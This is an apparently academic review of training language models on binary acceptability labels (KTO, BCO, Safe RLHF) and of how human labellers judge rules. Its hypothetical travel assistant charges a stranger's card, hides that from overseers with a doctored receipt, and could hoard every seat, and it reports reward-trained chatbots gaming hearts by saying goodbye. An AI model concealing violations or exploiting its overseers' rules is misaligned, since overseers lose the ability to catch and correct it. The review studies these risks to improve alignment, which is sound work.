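Many chatbots let users mark a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives developers cheap acceptability labels. Some developers use these labels instead of comparisons between responses, training the model to give more responses like the accepted ones. Others use them to limit harmful responses while the model learns from comparisons how to be helpful.

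### Training without pairs

A common way to train a language model on comparisons is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made that response:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. DPO raises the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

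Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without the pair. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, takes its name from two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. If $z_0$ is the reference point, the loss for a single labelled response is

$$\ell(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is acceptable} \\ 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is unacceptable} \end{cases}$$

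where $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point is the average implicit reward of the model's own responses:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

This average is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model and the original one. Sampling fresh responses is slow, so KTO estimates the average by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the implicit rewards, and replacing a negative average with zero.

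### Below average, but not forbidden

Suppose the travel assistant is a language model that originally chose each of the five options 20% of the time. The table shows how it might behave after some training on the overseer's labels.

| Option | Label | Probability now | Implicit reward | Reward minus reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct flight | acceptable | 30% | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| B, flight with a stop | acceptable | 25% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
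| C, slow train | acceptable | 25% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| D, first class on another's card | unacceptable | 10% | −0.69 | −0.79 |
| E, no booking | unacceptable | 10% | −0.69 | −0.79 |

Every accepted option is above the reference point of 0.09 and every rejected option is below it, but the assistant still charges another person's card on one trip in ten. More training would usually make D rarer, because the loss keeps falling as D's reward falls. But an "unacceptable" label works as a penalty rather than a constraint. The loss sets no limit on how common D can be, and training may make D more common if this lowers the loss on other examples by more than it raises the loss on D.

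The reference point also prevents the model from representing some sets of verdicts. If the overseer accepted all five options, the model could not place them all above their own average. If A, B and C sold out, the model could not make both D and E less likely, because the probabilities of D and E must then add up to one. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that even a perfectly trained model's implicit reward differs from the true reward by an amount that depends on the prompt. The trained model therefore cannot be used to tell whether all the responses to a prompt are acceptable or none are.

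KTO also learns little from responses whose implicit reward is very far from the reference point. With $\beta = 0.1$, an unacceptable response whose reward is 50 above the reference point gets less than 3% of the maximum weight in the training update. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful because a label that contradicts the model so strongly may be a mistake, but they acknowledge that the model may also fail to learn from correct labels that are difficult. For a prohibition, these could be the most important labels, since they mark unacceptable responses that training has made much more likely. The researchers suggest giving "unacceptable" labels more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic language, which increases the penalty but still sets no limit on unacceptable responses.

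KTO works well as a substitute for training on comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that it matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, they trained a model with KTO on only one response per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error were nearly four points, so the two did about equally well. However, most of the labels came from splitting comparisons, with the preferred response marked desirable and the other undesirable. An "undesirable" response was one that had been judged worse than a particular alternative, and people might still have found it acceptable.

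### A reference point halfway between likes and dislikes

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why labels on single responses can replace comparisons. Their method, BCO, trains the model as a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses. Its implicit reward is the one above multiplied by $\beta$. For one accepted response with reward $r^+$ and one rejected response with reward $r^-$, the classifier's loss is the logarithm of

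$$\big(1+e^{-(r^+-\delta)}\big)\big(1+e^{\,r^--\delta}\big) = 1 + e^{-(r^+-r^-)} + e^{-(r^+-\delta)} + e^{\,r^--\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the reference point. The DPO loss is the logarithm of just the first two terms on the right. The classifier's loss is therefore always higher, and pushing it down also pushes down this upper bound on the DPO loss. The last two terms are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between $r^+$ and $r^-$, so BCO sets it halfway between the average reward of thumbs-up responses and that of thumbs-down responses.

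If $r^+ = 3$ and $r^- = 1$, the DPO loss is 0.13. With a reference point of 0, the classifier's loss is 1.36, because the rejected response's reward is above the reference point. Moving the reference point to 2 puts both responses on the correct side and cuts the loss to 0.63 without changing the model. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable therefore shifts with the model's rewards instead of staying where the overseer put it.

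BCO also corrects for differences between prompts. A chatbot that writes well but codes badly will get most of its thumbs-ups for writing and most of its thumbs-downs for code. BCO multiplies the weight of each thumbs-down by the estimated odds that a response to that prompt gets a thumbs-up. If users reject 80% of coding answers, each rejection gets a quarter of its original weight. This makes sense when the aim is to imitate comparisons, but it would be risky for learning prohibitions. If users rejected 99% of the answers to some dangerous kind of request, each rejection would get only about 1% of its original weight.

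Jung and colleagues tested BCO on simulated user feedback, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. A smaller model trained with BCO beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 16.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% when it was trained with the same classifier without the two corrections. KTO did not improve the smaller model on two of the three datasets. Responses that scored 4 received the same label as those that scored 1, so the labels identified the best responses rather than the acceptable ones.

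Researchers still build on KTO. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same type of reference point to train models that write code.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Real user feedback is sparser than these datasets suggest. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

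The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. The label was positive if the response got one and negative otherwise. Most of the negative labels therefore meant only that the user hadn't reacted, like the overseer's silence about the night bus. If a user found an answer acceptable but didn't react to it, the label was still negative.

The researchers first checked whether a reward model trained on labels for individual responses can rank responses to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of comparisons, randomly kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A model trained on these labels ranked new pairs only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap narrowed with more data. This is good evidence that a model can learn to rank responses without seeing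 them in pairs, but weaker evidence about acceptability, because each label still recorded the result of a comparison.

The heart predictor also worked well on live data. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. The team then used it as a training reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave each resulting chatbot at least a million prompts from real users.

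| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. It also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user whose messages made no sense.

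The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely like being refused. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Removing some of the affected training data barely helped with the refusals, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Han and colleagues suggest that it might be better to pursue hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would make helpfulness a constraint.

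### Treating other people's writing as a thumbs-down

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, use binary labels to teach a model one person's writing style. They label the person's own texts thumbs-up and other people's texts thumbs-down, although nobody has rejected them. Good reviews by different people have much in common, so a model that learns to avoid other people's reviews may also get worse at writing the target user's.

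In all five writing tasks, KTO and BCO produced texts with less word overlap with the user's real ones than ordinary training on the user's own history did. Ma and colleagues correct for the shared features by assuming that a fraction $\alpha$ of other people's data is really positive. If $L^-$ is the average loss when the model treats texts as negative, the loss on the truly negative part is

$$\frac{L^-(\text{others}) - \alpha\,L^-(\text{user})}{1-\alpha}$$

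The method estimates $\alpha$ from the similarity between users and replaces a negative result with zero. In review writing, it had an overlap score of 0.353, compared with 0.315 for BCO and 0.319 for ordinary training. It also had the highest overlap score in the other four tasks. A developer who trains on hearts could correct in a similar way for users who liked a response but didn't leave a heart, given a reliable estimate of how many there were.

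### Using safety verdicts to set a limit

Safe RLHF, the method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a reward model to the helpfulness rankings described earlier and a cost model to two kinds of safety data: safe-or-unsafe labels, and rankings of which response is more harmful. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response in a pair, the cost model $C$ minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

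where $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term puts the responses in order, and the other two place the boundary at zero. A Lagrange multiplier then keeps the average cost below a limit.

Safety labels and comparisons between responses both mattered in Dai and colleagues' work. When they replaced the cost model with a classifier trained to recognise unsafe responses, harmlessness improved much less, probably because labels alone do not rank the unsafe responses. Without the labels, the training had no boundary for deciding when to raise or lower the penalty. Chen and colleagues also add comparisons to their safety verdicts, to find which direction to move in.

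Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% on a single overall preference. After three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Each round after the first also included new prompts that researchers designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement did not come from the cost limit alone.

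### Comparisons with a single reward

Dai and colleagues also trained a model in the conventional way on the overall preferences. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. They then tried subtracting the cost from the reward with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but weakened the other, and the weights in between still did worse than the adjustable penalty.

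Later work found that the cost model may rank responses correctly but misjudge how bad the worst ones are. A limit on average cost depends on how bad each response is, which safe-or-unsafe labels do not record. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore train the cost model to score unsafe behaviour well above zero instead of just above it. In a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 20, the true average cost was 27 with a standard cost model and 18.5 with theirs.

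They also ran a small test on a language model with a billion parameters, using another model as the judge:

| Training method | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 80.7% | 82.1% |

The limit on cost seems to have improved both qualities, but the comparison probably exaggerates its benefit. Safe RLHF also achieved a higher reward than the model trained on reward alone, 4.05 compared with 2.78. A limit on cost cannot raise the highest reward a model could reach, so the model trained on reward alone was probably far from its optimum.

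*Safety as a Budget* (Bo Han, 2026) states the limits as rates, which are easier to interpret than average scores. A model that answers questions about images is allowed to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A second model estimates both rates. If its estimate is too high by $b$, training steers the true rate towards the limit minus $b$. The second model overestimated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the target was 10% − 16% = −6%, which no model can reach. The penalty for refusing therefore kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, which made it harder to teach the model to refuse harmful ones.

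A correction fitted to about 200 labelled responses per question reduced the error to about one percentage point. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training method | Help with harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected limits nearly halved the harm but also led to a few more refusals. The labels came from a third model rather than people, although a human audit largely confirmed them.

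The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a limit. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If the penalty for harm becomes five times as large, the spread grows too, and the update to the model hardly changes. With this standard scaling, the model with limits helped with 10.2% of harmful requests, no better than without limits. Bo Han obtained the improvement in the table by scaling the reward and the penalty separately before combining them.

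### What an average leaves out

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a limit on every response. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 have an average cost of −0.3, so a model could satisfy a limit of zero while giving one very harmful answer in ten.

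In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole range of a model's costs with the range before this stage of training, and can give extra weight to the worst responses. According to the cost model, 55% of responses were safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF, and between 88% and 97% with their method, depending on the weights, with 97% when only the worst responses counted. The same cost model was used in training, so these figures may be too favourable. When GPT-4o mini judged answers to a separate set of harmful requests, the version that counted only the worst responses was less harmful than Safe RLHF 29% of the time and more harmful 25% of the time, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Chittepu and colleagues did not test a model trained on a single reward.

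The trained model may also exceed the limit on average cost, because training estimates that cost from a sample of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the model to satisfy the limit with high probability. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost and extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images, again with separate annotations for helpfulness and safety.

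*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets constraints on individual training examples instead of a single constraint on their average. The method trains the model on ordinary instructions with good answers and on unsafe prompts with standard refusals, so it needs no rejected responses. Constraining individual examples is closer to a hard constraint, but it covers only the prompts in the training data. The model may still answer an unsafe prompt that resembles none of them.

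## Do acceptability labels capture human values better than preferences do?

People's judgements depend partly on the question they answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) asked people to rate chatbot responses from 1 to 7, and separately asked which of two responses was better or whether they were equal. It then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which response scored higher. The table shows the results for 500 pairs.

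| | Compared: equal | Compared: first is better | Compared: second is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Rated: first is higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Rated: second is higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59% of pairs. When GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both ways, the figure was 58%.

In most of these mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of the human pairs, while the methods contradicted each other by picking opposite winners in only 14%. A coarse scale produces ties even if the judge is perfectly consistent. For example, an overseer who ranks the five travel options from best to worst but has only two labels will show a mismatch on at least four of the ten pairs.

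The mismatch may also be no larger than ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's comparison matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table match 63.1% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of judgements, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that much of the inconsistency would remain if everyone used the same format.

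Some of the difference does come from the format. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points.

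### Newer evidence on the two formats

Ratings and comparisons agree more closely when researchers pool many judgements. On one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores correlated at 0.85 with scores calculated from people's pairwise comparisons.

Individual judgements are unstable in both formats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated 75 comparisons chose the same side 68% of the time, and 59% of the time when they had initially rated one response slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which annotators gave identical content different scores. It attributes about a third of these to preferences that people formed on the spot when several reasonable standards conflicted.

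Comparisons seem more sensitive than separate scores to features that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four language models as judges. They rewrote the losing response in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of the verdicts based on separate scores. When two responses were equally good by design, the judges gave them the same score at least 85% of the time, but called a tie at most 7% of the time when comparing them directly.

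These results favour judging one response at a time, but the rewriting test measured whether verdicts changed, not whether they were accurate. A judge that gave every response the same score would never change its verdict. Human comparisons can have a similar weakness. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared pieces of legal work, then judged matched pairs in which the researchers had reversed which piece was longer. *JudgmentBench* estimates that about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with its length. Some of that may be legitimate, since careful legal analysis often takes more words.

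### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Even when people judge one item at a time, the usefulness of an acceptability label also depends on how the question is worded. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and a set of rules for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants reported which features an item had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant reported any of the three. Another group saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. In each setting, 20 people from each group labelled each of 2,000 items.

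The two methods should give the same answers, but people found fewer violations when they judged directly whether the rule was broken. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was widest where the facts were debatable. Among meals that the people describing them disagreed about, 63% received significantly different labels from the two groups.

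Errors adding up across features may explain part of the gap. Somebody who wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time will report at least one of three absent features 14% of the time. But people judging the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which this effect would not explain. That comparison is not conclusive either, because they selected the features as reasons for a verdict and may have been reluctant to list faults in an item they had just cleared.

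Balagopalan and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Telling the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove it. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference.

In all four settings, models trained on feature labels wrongly predicted violations more often than models trained on direct verdicts. Using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. A company that wants its travel assistant to respect a ban on expensive tickets should therefore ask labellers whether a ticket breaks the policy, not whether it is expensive.

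Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when judging whether it breaks a rule, because a mistaken accusation could hurt somebody while a mistaken description is harmless. If so, the two groups may have seen the items the same way and differed only in how much evidence they needed before calling something a violation.

### Strict labellers and perceptive labellers

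Signal detection theory separates those two possibilities. Psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s and have used it to study tasks such as reading radar screens. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who check online posts for bullying. Each post gives the labeller an impression, which can be weak or strong. For harmless posts, the strength of the impression is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For posts that break the rule, the mean is $d'$ and the standard deviation is the same. The labeller rejects a post if the impression is stronger than a threshold $t$.

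If $H$ is the share of violations that the labeller rejects and $F$ is the share of harmless posts that the labeller rejects, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A larger $d'$ means that the labeller is better at telling violations from harmless posts. A lower $c$, called the criterion, means that the labeller is stricter. Here are three imaginary people checking travel bookings:

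| Labeller | Violations rejected | Acceptable bookings rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Lenient | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Perceptive | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

The strict and lenient labellers are equally good at telling violations from acceptable bookings. If half of the bookings break a rule, each labels 81% of bookings correctly, although the strict one rejects 62% and the lenient one 38%. In the noisy threshold model described earlier, strictness corresponds to the threshold $\tau$, and perceptiveness to low noise $\beta$.

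A labeller's strictness also shows how they weigh the two kinds of error, assuming that they are trying to keep the total cost of mistakes low. If a fraction $\phi$ of items are violations,

$$\frac{\text{cost of accepting a violation}}{\text{cost of rejecting an acceptable item}} = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\; e^{-t d' + d'^2/2}$$

The strict labeller has a threshold of 0.5 and the lenient one 1.5. If half the bookings are violations, the ratios are 2.7 and 0.37, so the strict labeller treats a missed violation as the worse mistake and the lenient one a false rejection. If only one booking in ten is a violation, the ratios are 24 and 3.3, so the same behaviour implies that even the lenient labeller treats a missed violation as the worse mistake.

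Raters differ greatly in how they use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts gave aesthetic scores from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. If a developer counted every score of 3 or more as acceptable, an item's label could depend heavily on who judged it. The same experts agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs, where a judge's strictness cancels out.

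Instructions can change how strict a judge is without making it better at telling cases apart, at least in language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation). All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritise answering. The average criterion was 0.30 when refusing was the priority and 0.55 when answering was. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, which is typical of the study, moving from the higher criterion to the lower would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit prompts also made models more willing to refuse, but did not reliably make them better at telling safe requests from unsafe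 ones. The most advanced models answered only about 30 requests per condition, so their results are less certain. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same distinction to how language models decide when to act.

Nobody has shown that human labellers respond to guidelines in this way, but a developer could find out by calculating $d'$ and $c$ before and after changing the guidelines. This requires knowing which items are violations. *Fairness On The Ground* uses an expert's verdict on a sample of posts to determine this. Balagopalan and colleagues had no such standard, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

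The model can also mislead. It fits poorly if posts fall into three groups, such as clearly harmful, clearly harmless and ambiguous. A low $d'$ could mean either that the task is hard or that the labeller is careless.

### Values and limits

Whether acceptability labels capture human values better than preferences do depends on which part of those values a learner needs. As the identifiability results showed, acceptability labels usually tell a learner less than comparisons do about how much the overseer likes each option, but only the labels show directly which options the overseer rules out.

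*PairPref* (2026) shows that preferences can miss what acceptability labels capture. Annotators marked every acceptable reply among the candidates for 400 situations. In 46 situations at least one annotator found no acceptable reply, and in 20 of those both did. If annotators who found none had been asked to choose the better reply instead, they would have chosen one they considered unacceptable, and a learner would have had no sign of that.

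A preference also combines several judgements into one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises developers for confusing people's overall preferences with their judgements about particular norms. Separate questions about helpfulness and safety, like those used in Safe RLHF, avoid this confusion.

None of this shows that labellers draw the line in the right place. Even a direct question about limits gets answers that depend on how strict and attentive the labellers are and how well they understand the rule.

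### The case for learning what not to do

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that knowing what not to do may be enough for an AI system to avoid catastrophe. He reasoned that ordinary AI research already makes systems better at doing useful things, so the dangerous gap is in their knowledge of limits. A system that reliably respected human norms would not have to know what the best future looks like. People could use it as a tool, stay in charge, and work out their values over time.

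Shah also expects norms to be easier to learn than values. People struggle to define their values, but even children learn not to drop litter or take other people's things. Researchers can also already test whether a system follows familiar norms. Shah claims only that learning norms is easier than learning human values in full, not that it is easier than every other approach to safety. The argument also assumes that ordinary research will keep supplying useful goals, and that systems with such goals will stay within the norms they have learned. It therefore gives a reason to study norms, but doesn't show that learning them would be enough.

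Preference learning usually treats behaviour as an attempt to maximise something. Demski points out in *Learning Normativity* that norms come from complicated negotiations between people, so there may be no set of values that the norms maximise. The motivating example is language, where native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is correct even though they cannot state all the rules of grammar. They also often make mistakes, which a learner that only imitated them would copy.

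Linguists already rely on acceptability judgments. Huang and Ferreira (2020) explain in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* that asking native speakers whether a sentence is acceptable provides negative evidence, meaning evidence of what the language does not allow. They recommend analysing the answers with signal detection theory, which gives separate measures of how well speakers distinguish good sentences from bad ones and how biased they are towards accepting or rejecting sentences.

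Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects to the comparison with language because there is no single standard of correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and good writing takes more than good grammar. Demski's argument does not seem to need a single standard, but the objection does mean that a learner must know the context of each label, since a verdict on a sentence in a news report may be wrong for the same sentence in a novel.

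Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make that dependence on context part of the goal. They argue that a reward function may be unable to represent even one person's values, because people do not always weigh different values on a common scale. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and change them as circumstances change. In their view, an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system.

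For the travel assistant, the role explains why D\*, the last seat that saves the sale, is unacceptable. The colleague may strongly prefer D\*, and a system that only satisfied those preferences would have no reason to refuse. But the cardholder also has a stake in how booking assistants behave, and would hardly agree to a standard that let assistants charge strangers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review, and do not present it as a decisive argument for any of its theses.

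Hadfield, also one of Balagopalan's co-authors, argues from the needs of groups. One person can collect water while another gathers berries only if each is confident that the other will share. Shared judgements about what is acceptable provide that confidence, and on this view they shape people's preferences as well as restraining them. Adding up individuals' preferences would therefore miss the system of shared judgements that produced them.

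That system includes more than its written rules. *Silly Rules* gives the example of a speed limit. Whether a driver has broken it in practice may depend on visibility and whether children were nearby, so the rule people enforce can differ from the one they announced. This is a point in favour of verdicts on real cases, which can record how people apply a rule.

Shah, Demski, Zhi-Xuan and Hadfield all give reasons to learn norms, but none proposes relying on acceptability labels alone. Demski considers good-or-bad feedback one useful source among several and warns against treating approval as a gold standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet the ideal of a good assistant, which involves more than avoiding violations. Hadfield wants systems that can work out the norms of a new group, and a fixed collection of labels is closer to the list of norms she warns against.

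### Objections and replies

One objection is that acceptability labels do not give an agent a goal. An assistant that always books the slow train never does anything unacceptable, but it is little help to a colleague in a hurry. Norms also include positive duties, such as helping an injured person, which can be harder to learn from examples of forbidden acts.

This is a good reason not to use acceptability labels as the only source of information about an objective, but they can still be used as limits, because the goal can come from elsewhere, as it does in Safe RLHF. Shah's argument has the same structure. The labels can also cover positive duties if the overseer labels failures to act, such as booking nothing.

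Another objection is that norms vary between groups and change over time, so a model trained on one group's verdicts might enforce them on everyone else. Balagopalan and colleagues expect verdicts on rules to vary with culture, place and period, and all of their participants came from one online labour platform.

In reply, Hadfield proposes teaching the general skill of finding out what a group accepts, which she calls normative competence. A newcomer to a community can usually work out its norms by watching, and Hadfield recommends paying particular attention to what people punish. Her lab is testing whether this also helps language model agents. Her example of a system without the skill is an image generator that has learned it is bad to draw only white men and applies this to a request for German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would either know the context or ask what the picture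 was for.

Preferences also vary between people, so the objection does not favour comparisons. But normative competence does not settle whose norms should count when groups disagree. If 60% of people accept a practice that exploits the other 40%, a system that learns the majority's verdict perfectly will take part in the exploitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would require a standard that the people affected could agree on. That would protect the minority, but agreement may take a long time or never come, and the system needs some rule in the meantime.

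A more serious problem is that labels leave out the reasons for a rule, and people wrote their rules with other people in mind. Suppose an overseer allows assistants to hold a refundable seat while they wait for approval. Human assistants hold one or two, but software could hold every seat on the plane, and each reservation would look like the ones the overseer had accepted. The rule was reasonable only because no human assistant could make hundreds of reservations at once.

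The most direct remedy is to collect reasons along with verdicts. In a study by Balagopalan and colleagues, participants who judged rules also selected the features that justified each verdict. Whether they did this before or after giving the verdict made no significant difference, so asking for reasons need not distort the labels. Hadfield goes further and suggests training models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate with others. But a list of features can leave out the assumptions behind a verdict. It would show that an overseer accepted a reservation because the seat was refundable, but not that the overseer assumed there would be only a few reservations. And a model that learns to produce convincing justifications may become better at defending bad behaviour.

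One objection is that a system may learn only to appear acceptable, because overseers can judge only what they see. If a travel assistant charges another person's card but shows a receipt without the cardholder's name, the overseer may accept the booking, and training will then reinforce the concealment.

In signal detection terms, hiding the evidence reduces $d'$. The lenient labeller from the earlier table catches 69% of violations when $d'$ is 2. If the assistant disguises its violations so well that $d'$ falls to 0.5, the same labeller catches only 16%. The labeller still rejects 7% of acceptable bookings, so that rate doesn't reveal the problem. To catch 69% of violations again by being stricter, the labeller would have to reject half of all acceptable bookings.

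Comparisons are vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation, and were more so in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues. But those experiments changed only the style of the responses. Someone comparing two receipts might notice that one lacks a name, but could more easily miss this when looking at a single receipt. The evidence does not show which format better exposes deliberate concealment.

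Demski's approach offers a partial answer by treating every piece of feedback as fallible and letting people give feedback on how a system reached its result as well as on the result itself. Jérémy notes that this creates a regress, because people's judgements about the process can be mistaken too, and so can their judgements about those judgements. Looking at the process can still help in practice. An overseer who labels the bank's record of the payment will see whose card the assistant used, as long as the assistant cannot alter the record.
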